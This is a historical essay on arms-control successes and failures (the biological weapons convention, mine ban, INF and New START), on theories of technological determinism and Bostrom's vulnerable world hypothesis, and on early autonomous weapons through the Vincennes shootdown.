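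No one can know whether he saved the world, as people often say he did. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might well have waited for the radars to confirm an attack. But they would have had only minutes to decide. According to Podvig, Soviet planners wanted to be able to retaliate while an attack was still under way, partly because about 40% of their silos were too weak to survive a nearby explosion.

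## Weapons that states limited or gave up, 1963–2026

Powerful states have given up several kinds of weapon that their rivals could still build. Each case tests the claim that no participant in an arms race can stop it. Biological weapons are the most revealing case because the United States gave them up unilaterally while the Soviet Union continued its program.

### Nixon's renunciation and the Soviet biological programme

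By 1969 the United States had working biological weapons. In trials in the Pacific, germs sprayed from an aircraft had infected monkeys on boats many miles downwind. On 25 November that year, President Richard Nixon announced that the country would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, regardless of what other countries did. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

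Biological weapons were of little extra use to a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Diseases act slowly and can spread to the attacker's own side. Biological weapons are also cheap, so American research might have shown poorer countries how to get a weapon of mass killing. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had been arguing against these weapons to officials since 1963, and he knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard. His lobbying is some evidence that well-meaning people can change the outcome, although the policy he wanted also suited American interests.

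The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans developing, making and storing biological weapons, whereas the Geneva Protocol bans only their use. But the convention has no inspectors, and a member that suspects another of cheating can only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while building its second generation of biological weapons, and the work continued into the 1990s, as Scharre and Lamberth recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). Around 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. Its scientists used new genetic engineering techniques to make germs that antibiotics could not kill. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had promoted the idea to the leadership, partly to get money for biology, which had suffered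 badly under Stalin.

Outsiders know about the programme mainly from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and published a memoir, *Biohazard*, in 1999. Alibek estimated that the total workforce peaked at about 60,000, a figure that includes many people in supporting jobs. He also said that a plant he had run at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make 300 tons of anthrax in less than a year. That was its wartime capacity, and it never made anything close to that much, but American officials who visited in 1995 did find giant fermenters there.

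Anthrax also leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979, killing at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, which Meselson at first found plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and in 1994 Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The military's records are still closed, so the amounts it produced remain uncertain.

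This case counts against the claim that no one can stop alone. The United States stopped, its rival did not, and it is hard to see how keeping American germs would have protected anyone from Soviet ones. (A country without nuclear weapons might have judged differently.)

The Soviet biological weapons programme also counts against the hope that one side's restraint will encourage the other's, because it expanded after the Americans had closed theirs. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon was lying about the closure. In December 1991 he toured the American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw that the weapons work had ended. To some extent, then, Soviet scientists were racing a rival that did not exist, as the Americans had in 1944, and both sides could have learned the truth through inspections. But this reading is generous, because the Soviet government had signed a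 treaty banning these weapons while preparing to break it.

### Gas, lasers, mines and radioactive dust

Other weapons that states have given up differ in how useful they were and how easily anyone could check.

| Weapon | What states gave up | Military value | How others check | Whether the limit held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Development and stocks, 1972 | Small for a nuclear power | No inspections | Not in the Soviet Union |
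| Chemical | Development and stocks, 1993 | Moderate | International inspectors | Mostly, with Syria the worst violator |
| Blinding lasers | Use, 1995 | Moderate | No formal system | Yes |
| Anti-personnel mines | Use and stocks, 1997 | High for a country defending a land border | Members report on their stocks | Widely, until five European members left |
| Radiological | Programmes, with no treaty | Low | No formal system | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
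| Intermediate-range missiles | All American and Soviet ground-launched ones, 1987 | High | Inspectors and satellites | For about 25 years |

Unlike the biological convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who watched members destroy their declared stocks. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. Syria used gas before and after it joined in 2013, often against civilians without masks. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denied. Gas still has some military value. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks and protective suits, which slows troops down and worsens their aim.

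States banned blinding lasers before armies had started to rely on them, although a Chinese company was already advertising one. The ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers that dazzle temporarily. States therefore lost little by agreeing, which is probably why the ban has held without inspections.

Landmines are the best evidence that campaigners can influence governments. In 1980 governments agreed on rules to keep mines away from civilians, but many armies ignored them. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. At a conference in 1995, only 14 governments supported a total ban. Two years later 122 signed one, and by 2022 states had destroyed or removed from their arsenals more than 53 million mines. Most of these governments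 probably would not have acted so quickly, or at all, without the campaign.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and many of the countries that did were giving up a weapon they no longer expected to need. Russian forces laid mines across Ukraine after the invasion of 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty, and all five were out by the end of February 2026. All five are near Russia, a powerful state that had kept its mines, and their governments concluded that going without mines was too dangerous.

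Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union both tested them in the early Cold War and then lost interest, according to a 2020 article in *International Security* by Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter. The material decayed in storage, endangered the people handling it and took up reactor capacity that could have made plutonium for bombs. In 1979 the two governments jointly proposed a ban, but it never became a treaty. Losing interest and proposing a ban hardly shows restraint, because both countries already had nuclear weapons, which were deadlier.

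### Nuclear limits during the Cold War

Nuclear weapons are a harder test because their military value is so high. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. By August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. A ban on underground tests would have needed inspectors to tell small explosions from earthquakes. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. Testing therefore moved underground, and both superpowers carried out most of their tests after signing. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of new warheads.

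The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, was meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Many people at the time expected 25 to 30 nuclear powers within a few decades, and today there are nine. Inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments declared, and relied on intelligence agencies to find secret ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists Iraq as a case where the agencies failed. The treaty is a success, but under it the superpowers mostly had to keep other countries out of the race, which was easier than limiting themselves.

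The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991 while each other's inspectors watched. This is the clearest case of rivals giving up valuable weapons, because the missiles could reach their targets with very little warning. Both countries did, however, keep missiles of similar range on aircraft and at sea.

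Russia later tested missiles that the INF Treaty prohibited, and the United States formally accused it of a violation in 2014. Both governments also worried about China, which had never been a party and could build these missiles without limit. The treaty ended in 2019. Russia has since fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine with conventional warheads, and has deployed it in Belarus.

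### Warhead numbers and the end of New START

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986. In January 2026 it had 12,187, a fall of 83%. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, when the Cold War rivalry had largely ended, so it is weaker evidence that states can stop an arms race than its size suggests.

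Some of the cuts came without a treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. This is hard to reconcile with Trachtenberg and colleagues' conclusion that there was no evidence the Soviet Union ever reciprocated American restraint. But the Soviet Union was by then collapsing, and both governments feared that someone might lose control of the weapons.

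The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling ones they had already retired. The number available for use reached a low of 9,272 in 2017 and has risen every year since, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

| January 2026 | Available for use | Including retired warheads |
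|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| Six other countries | 1,025 | 1,105 |
| Total | 9,745 | 12,187 |

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, those of the United States and Russia. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, though both governments said they were keeping to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two arsenals without a binding cap for the first time in more than fifty years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

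Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump did not accept the offer and asked for a treaty that included China. Fox News reported in *No limits, no inspections* (2026) that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one nuclear power was inappropriate in 2026. Russia wanted any wider deal to cover Britain and France. China responds that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

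Trump said in May that Xi Jinping had responded very positively when he suggested a three-way cap. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks with the United States should have begun "yesterday". On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and that no country should ever start one. They also promised talks on nuclear dangers but set no date and did not mention a treaty, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. Reagan and Gorbachev made much the same declaration in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty, so the new one may also lead to an agreement.

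All three countries are meanwhile building new weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe the main programmes:

- China added about 20 warheads in 2025 and has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either rival. By an American estimate it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. It still keeps most of its warheads in storage.
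- Russia has nearly finished replacing its Soviet-era strategic forces. Its heavy Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its flight tests. In October 2025 Russia tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile over a claimed 14,000 kilometres.
- The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. The new Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost, so the missile it was meant to replace in the 2030s will stay in service until at least 2050.

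Mismanagement has probably delayed Russia's Sarmat missile and the United States' Sentinel more than any treaty has, since New START let both countries modernise within its limits. Either country could expand its deployed arsenal most quickly by putting stored warheads on missiles it already has.

### When restraint works

Scharre and Lamberth propose two sets of conditions for successful arms control. States have to want a limit, which depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its cruelty, its danger to civilians or its tendency to destabilise. They also have to be able to keep the limit, which is easier if it is clear, their forces can obey it in practice, each side can see what the other is doing, and few countries need to agree.

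Military value explains much of why states give up some weapons and keep others. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, yet states have banned gas and kept nuclear weapons. But a weapon's value also depends on what else its owner has. Biological weapons seemed dispensable to Nixon, who had a nuclear arsenal, but the Soviet leadership, which also had one, employed tens of thousands of people to work on them. Mines seemed dispensable to Finland until Russia invaded Ukraine. This explanation also risks being circular if the main evidence that a weapon had little value is that states gave it up. The INF Treaty avoids this problem because both sides had invested heavily in the missiles it banned and regarded them as important.

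How horrifying a weapon is, by itself, predicts much less about whether states will limit it or give it up. Soldiers may legally kill an enemy with a bullet but may not use a laser designed to blind him, and police forces use expanding bullets that armies are supposed to avoid.

The case for clear lines is strong. Rules about where to lay mines failed, while the total ban changed what most countries did. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities, but this restraint collapsed after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin. The rule against using gas was easier to obey because leaders could keep the shells locked away, where nobody could use them by accident. But a line can be less simple than it looks. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions forbids them "under any circumstances", but its definition allowed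 Australia to keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions.

Verification matters more for bans on possession than for bans on use. If an army uses gas or blinding lasers, its victims will notice, but a government can hide a stockpile. That is why the lack of inspectors mattered so much for the ban on biological weapons. Inspections also cannot keep a government in a treaty it has decided to leave.

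The two superpowers could negotiate more easily because few countries made the weapons, and their treaties became harder to sustain as China grew stronger. But the mine ban spread widely even though many countries could make mines, so having few producers is not essential.

Fear of retaliation was a factor in many of the wartime cases. James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, and found that one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) quotes his conclusion that "unilateral restraint is rare". Nixon's decision during the Vietnam War was an exception, but it concerned a weapon he did not need.

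The legal scholar Maas puts more weight on people and ideas in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, arguing that established norms can slow the spread of weapons and that organised groups of experts can get arms control started. Meselson's role fits this argument well. The mine campaign does too, except that most of its pressure came from activists and aid organisations rather than experts.

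None of these tests measures how often restraint succeeds. Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control since ancient times and count only six as outright failures, with another six that did not last. But the list leaves out weapons that no one tried to limit, and some of the successes, such as the ban on weapons on the moon, stopped something that hardly anyone wanted to do. They also rate the biological convention as generally successful, which is fair judging by use in war but much too generous judging by compliance.

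The usual histories also omit weapons that were abandoned early, because these leave few records. A cancelled project has no battles, veterans or museum pieces, and its files may stay secret for decades, as those on radiological weapons did. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. His essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), notes that many people had thought these technologies inevitable. If such cases are easy to overlook, the usual histories make races look harder to stop than they are.

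The correction can go too far, because many projects ended over cost or engineering problems, and Maas says many of his cases need further investigation. Violations also leave few public records. Until Pasechnik defected in 1989, anyone compiling such a list would have had suspicions about Sverdlovsk but no inside account of Biopreparat, and could easily have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success.

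## The general argument that competition overrides good intentions, 1954–2019

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Mostly critics use the term, and few scholars apply it to themselves. The nuclear arms race made the view more persuasive, because governments kept building weapons that many of the scientists involved had come to oppose.

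The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made an influential version of this argument in a 1954 book later translated as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean every method people use to get the most efficient result, in administration and advertising as much as in engineering. Once people can measure which method works best, he argued, they adopt it almost automatically and only appear to choose. He quoted the politician Jacques Soustelle's remark that the atomic bomb was necessary because it was possible. Huntington wrote much the same about arms races in 1958.

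The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that large technical systems work only under certain conditions, so people change their laws, habits and eventually goals to meet those conditions. He thought people had stopped asking what their machines were for, not that the machines had wills of their own.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the fear beyond governments in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a large organisation, but Joy expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to require mainly knowledge, so that small groups could use them for mass destruction. He also expected commercial competition to drive their development. He proposed giving up the most dangerous research, and took encouragement from the American decision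 to abandon biological weapons.

The blogger Scott Alexander put the argument in its most general form in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), named after a god to whom people supposedly sacrificed children in exchange for victory. In his account, one competitor finds a way to get ahead by sacrificing something that everyone values. The others copy the sacrifice or drop out, until nobody is ahead and everyone has lost what they sacrificed. His examples include arms races, fish farmers who pollute a shared lake, and rats on a crowded island that give up art to spend more time looking for food.

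In Ellul's account, people adopt the efficient method because they have come to value efficiency. In Alexander's, they may hate what they are doing but continue because stopping alone would ruin them. Few people would want an agreement to stop if Ellul is right, whereas if Alexander is right, such an agreement would be popular but difficult to enforce.

Alexander also explained why things are not already much worse. Many competitors have resources to spare, and physical limits restrain some abuses. Markets and elections partly reward people for giving others what they want, and governments and social customs help people co-operate. He feared that new technology would weaken most of these protections.

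Some of his critics thought even this was too gloomy. A discussion of *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) points out that scientists have worked together to improve poor statistical methods, and that most corrupt governments steal only a small part of their country's wealth. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that his conclusions depend on people being completely selfish, and that the outcome would change if they were only 95% selfish.

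How much a state must care about its rival before it holds back depends on the stakes. In the prisoner's dilemma scored from 1 to 4, a state that builds a weapon gains one point and its rival loses two. The state will therefore hold back only if it values its rival's points more than half as much as its own, which is a lot to ask of a government that fears attack. Valuing them about 5% as much would be enough only if building did the rival twenty times as much harm as it did the builder good. Pollution that affects thousands of neighbours might do that much harm relative to the polluter's gain.

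### Dafoe's selection mechanism

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an explanation of technological determinism that did not treat technology as if it had a will. He called it military–economic adaptationism, and it works much like natural selection:

1. Groups adopt different technologies, for reasons that may include profit, religion or accident.
2. Some of these technologies make a group richer or stronger in war.
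3. Groups without them fall behind. They then copy the leaders, or lose people, territory and wealth to them.
4. The groups that remain use similar technology, whatever their members originally wanted.

Historians had long objected that technology only opens a door, and that people are free to choose whether to walk through it. Dafoe replied in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

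Selection can work without any conquest. Suppose ten countries start with equal economies, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth from 1% a year to 3%. If the others refuse to copy it, its share of their combined output rises from 10% to 44% after a century and 85% after two. The other countries have kept to their principles, but they have lost most of their influence. (Without war or imitation, however, the process takes a very long time.)

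Dafoe expects the mechanism to hold only when competition is strong and the technology makes a real difference to wealth or military power. Selection can produce a clear pattern over centuries and across many societies, but a historian who studies one invention over ten years may find mostly arguments, accidents and dead ends.

Japan's government, for example, could do without new weapons only while no serious rival was nearby. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the country had internal peace and little contact with foreign powers for more than two centuries, and its gunmaking stagnated. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy.

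Dafoe wants to explain long-run patterns such as the growth in civilisations' energy use and the steady improvement of computer chips. He also mentions the rapid recovery of Germany and Japan after 1945. Farming is probably his best example. It spread even though it seems to have left the typical person less healthy, which is hard to explain if history is simply the sum of what people want. Computer chips are weaker evidence because chip companies agreed on shared technical targets for years, so co-operation as well as competition contributed to the smooth trend.

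Dafoe, who was working at Google DeepMind when he gave the interview, said he had joined partly because the ideas and character of a few decision-makers can matter a great deal at critical moments. This is consistent with his theory, which concerns long-run patterns, but it makes the theory a poor guide to any single decision.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Dafoe's theory explains why dangerous technology might spread, but not how much damage it could do. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom argues that they have avoided a black one so far through luck rather than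 careful policy.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three parts:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes.
- No one can reliably make states co-operate when their vital interests are at stake.
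- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

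The simplest kind of black ball would make mass destruction easy. Bostrom imagines that, after Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, physicists had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and each person he told might have passed the secret on. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, about 8,000 people alive today would want to.

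A more destructive technology can cause a catastrophe even if it is harder to use. If a team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a germ capable of killing billions, a single success would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Good intentions offer little protection, because a tiny minority could cause the disaster even if nearly everyone else opposed it.

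Another kind of black ball would give a few powerful states a reason to attack first. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track, missile launches were hard to detect, and a nuclear explosion could destroy other nuclear weapons from much further away. Whoever struck first might then escape retaliation, so each side would have a strong reason to do so. The real Cold War may have come closer to this than people thought. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that the United States at one time knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were.

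Competition can also lead people to accept a risk of accidental disaster. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had indicated a 1% chance, and ten more years of study were needed to be sure. The scientists would have wanted to wait, but fear of a German bomb might have persuaded them to go ahead and risk everyone's life, although Germany had already scaled back its programme.

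He also describes vulnerabilities that don't require rivalry between great powers. Millions of people might each do something slightly harmful because it saved them money, as in a much worse version of global warming. An experiment that everyone had sensibly agreed to run might also prove catastrophic.

### Bostrom's remedies and their dangers

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safer. The first is to restrict technology. He thinks stopping all technological progress is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but he supports avoiding especially dangerous research, such as work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers. He also wants protective technology to arrive before the weapons it protects against.

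Bostrom's second possibility is to change people's motives. This could help where only a few governments can do the harm, but would help little where almost anyone can. He estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%. The number of such people needed to cause a disaster is uncertain by several powers of ten, and halving the group shrinks it by only 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty covers three to six powers, the chance that halving takes the group below the number needed is between 10% and 5%.

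The two remaining remedies are much more drastic. The first is policing good enough to stop almost any individual from preparing an attack. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious behaviour, and officers can send a drone or the police. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. The second is a global authority strong enough to make states co-operate. In principle, a single dominant superpower could play this role.

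Bostrom acknowledges that stronger policing and a world government would both create dangers. A government could use mass surveillance to crush opposition, and people might become afraid to say anything unusual. If a bad ideology or interest group captured a world government, there might be nowhere left to try something better. Stronger policing could also make war between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their people.

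He thinks waiting until a black ball appears would be risky, because a surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. One compromise would be to build the system early but use it sparingly, and require several independent bodies to approve each use. But a future government could remove those safeguards when the cameras were already in place.

Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, and the answer depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose the chance of a devastating invention is 0.1% a year, and the chance that a world government becomes a permanent tyranny is 0.5% a year. Over a century, the probabilities are about 10% and 39%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, creating a world government to prevent the invention adds more risk than it removes, but swapping the two numbers reverses the conclusion.

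A world government would also be hard to create. A state that tried to become powerful enough to govern the world would frighten its rivals, who might arm to stop it and so start the kind of race that a world government is supposed to prevent. A treaty would avoid this, but states could negotiate one only if they could already co-operate on their most vital interests.

### The arithmetic of one defector

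Even if nearly everyone behaves well, a large group may still contain someone who does not. Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous technology, and each independently has a 90% chance of deciding not to. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 100 developers, it is about 1 in 38,000. For a 90% chance that none of the ten builds it, each would need an almost 99% chance of refraining.

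The unilateralist's curse, a problem named by Bostrom and two colleagues, does not depend on competition. Ten scientists might all want to protect the public but disagree about whether publishing a discovery is safe. The most optimistic of them will then decide for everyone, even if that person is mistaken.

The low figure depends heavily on the developers deciding independently. If all ten followed the same advice and always made the same decision, the chance that none would build would be 0.9. In a more realistic case, international relations are calm half the time, when each developer refrains with probability 0.99, and tense the other half, when the probability falls to 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that all ten refrain rises to 0.51.

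| Ten developers | Chance that nobody builds |
|---|---|
| Independent decisions, each refrains with probability 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Half calm and half tense, with the same average | 0.51 |
| All make the same decision | 0.90 |
| Seeing others hold back raises each probability to 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Inspectors stop four out of five attempts | 0.82 |
| Both visibility and inspectors | 0.90 |

When developers' decisions are correlated, an average of one in ten still builds, but the builders are bunched together, so a bad year may produce several at once. Making developers' work visible to one another helps if they were building mainly because they wrongly thought that others were, but seeing a real rival at work may persuade the rest to join in. Enforcement is more dependable if inspectors find the work early and someone has the power to stop it.

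The calculation also assumes that one defector is enough to cause disaster, which is not always true. Publishing an easy recipe for a weapon might be irreversible, but when the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons, the United States remained safe enough without any of its own.

People who work on dangerous technology often argue that someone else would build it anyway. Bostrom replies that each developer still affects when it arrives, and that a delay of even a month might matter. Suppose each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of building the technology in any given year, with the risk spread evenly over time. If one of them quits for good, the expected arrival is delayed by about five and a half weeks. That is a modest gain, but it could be worth having if others used the time to prepare a defence.

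### Social construction and political choice

From the 1980s, many sociologists rejected determinism in favour of the social construction of technology, the idea that social groups decide what a technology is for and what form it takes. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's study of the bicycle showed that its modern shape was not inevitable. Young men liked high-wheeled bicycles because riding them was fast and daring, while other riders considered them dangerous. The air-filled tyre began as a way to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until riders using it started winning races.

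The history of the bicycle supports both sides. People disagreed about what it was for, and those disagreements shaped its design, but competition helped decide which tyres it used. Donald MacKenzie's finding that institutions chose to make missiles more accurate similarly shows that governments had a choice about accuracy, but not that a superpower could have done without missiles.

Dafoe studied in a Cornell department prominent in this tradition, and recalls being told that technological determinism was a straw man. He thinks the two sides were mostly answering different questions. Interviews and archives are good for explaining why engineers chose one design, but much less useful for explaining why societies across the world ended up with similar technology.

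A more political objection is that believing a technology is inevitable can help make it so. Dotson (2015) argues that determinism is antidemocratic because citizens who consider a technology unavoidable have no reason to debate it. He extends this criticism to "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should not need approval in advance. Truman's belief that he had no choice about the hydrogen bomb fits this objection.

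Dafoe answers this kind of criticism by arguing that reformers need an accurate picture of what they can change, because otherwise they may waste effort on changes that competition will undo. This advice is good only if the picture is accurate. A government that wrongly believes it cannot stop will miss real chances to do so.

### Whether anything could prove the theory wrong

The selection theory is hard to disprove. It attributes arms races to competition, but when states give up a weapon, a defender of the theory can say that the weapon was not useful enough or that not enough time has passed. The first explanation does not fit the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because both superpowers valued the missiles they destroyed. But the treaty eventually collapsed, as Dafoe's theory would predict, and without a limit on how long to wait, no case of restraint can count against the theory.

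Nuclear weapons are a harder case for him. They are the most powerful weapons ever built, but only nine states have them. Germany and Japan have not built their own, yet both are among the world's largest economies. A defender could answer that American nuclear weapons protect both countries and that the great powers have worked to stop other states from getting the bomb. Both points are true, but they mean that alliances and treaties can block selection for generations.

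The elimination of states has also become rarer. Few have disappeared through conquest since 1945, and Bostrom notes that some scholars think conquest has become less profitable. A government that falls behind may lose influence, but it will usually survive and can change course later. Firms go bankrupt much more often than states disappear, so Dafoe's mechanism should put more pressure on firms.

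## Autonomous weapons before the war in Ukraine, 1943–2021

No government had to make one big decision about autonomous weapons, as Truman did about the hydrogen bomb. Engineers automated small tasks one at a time, usually because people were too slow or too far away to do them. Navies had been using weapons that choose their own targets for about seventy years before anyone campaigned against them.

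### Torpedoes, guns and loitering munitions

In September 1943 German submarines began firing the Zaunkönig, a torpedo that steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers. It compared the noise on the left and right of its nose and turned towards the louder side. It could not distinguish German propellers from British ones, so submarine crews had orders to dive deep and keep quiet after firing. Within weeks Allied escorts were towing noisemakers to divert it.

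Ship defence guns came next. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 1,500 metres in five seconds, which is too little time for a sailor to identify it, aim and fire. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, does all three by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. Its computer ignores objects that are moving away or moving too slowly, and fires at those on course to hit the ship.

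Ships have been hit both when Phalanx was on standby and when it was running automatically. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. In 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. Another ship's Phalanx, running automatically, fired at the cloud and hit the Missouri.

A loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone, circles over an area until it finds a target. An article in The Verge, reproduced by Rešlová in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the Israeli Harpy, developed in the 1980s to destroy air defences. Crews often switch off their radars because the signals reveal their position, so the Harpy can wait for up to nine hours and dive at a radar when it comes on.

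| Weapon | What it senses | What it decides | What people have already fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaunkönig torpedo | Propeller noise | Which ship to steer towards | The direction of launch, the pitch of the noise, and how far it runs before homing |
| Phalanx gun | Radar echoes | Whether an object threatens the ship, and when to fire | The criteria for a threat, and whether automatic firing is on |
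| Harpy | Radar transmissions | Which radar to attack, and when | The search area and the kinds of signal |

The Harpy leaves the most undecided at launch, because it may destroy a radar that nobody knew about then. People disagree about whether this makes it the kind of autonomous weapon that campaigners worry about. Its manufacturer calls it an autonomous weapon, but a definition broad enough to include it may also include landmines. All three weapons respond to simple signals. A child walking down a street does not give off radar waves, as the analyst Zak Kallenborn told The Verge. However, a weapon that recognises people from camera images could mistake the child for a soldier.

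### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined a powerful radar with computers that could track many aircraft at once. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the Aegis data were accurate and that the crew had misreported them, although the case is known as one in which sailors trusted a machine too much.

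The first mistake was to misidentify the airliner, which had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. An operator selected the airliner on his screen but for almost 90 seconds left his equipment set to receive identification signals from the airport. He picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter.

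The second mistake came when another sailor reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up, although the radar showed it climbing through 12,000 feet at about 380 knots. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking the display in front of him. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, meaning that a person convinced of a story unconsciously changes the evidence to fit it.

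The captain, William Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The investigators thought he might have held his fire if he had relied only on the data from the ship's combat system.

In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, gives the computers a larger share of the blame. Cox writes that the computers had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American jet descending far away. When Rogers asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' psychological explanation, though both could have contributed.

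Cox also writes that David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, noticed that the aircraft was climbing and giving off no fighter radar signals, and decided it was an airliner. He didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture than he had, so if anyone trusted Aegis too much that day, it was probably Carlson.

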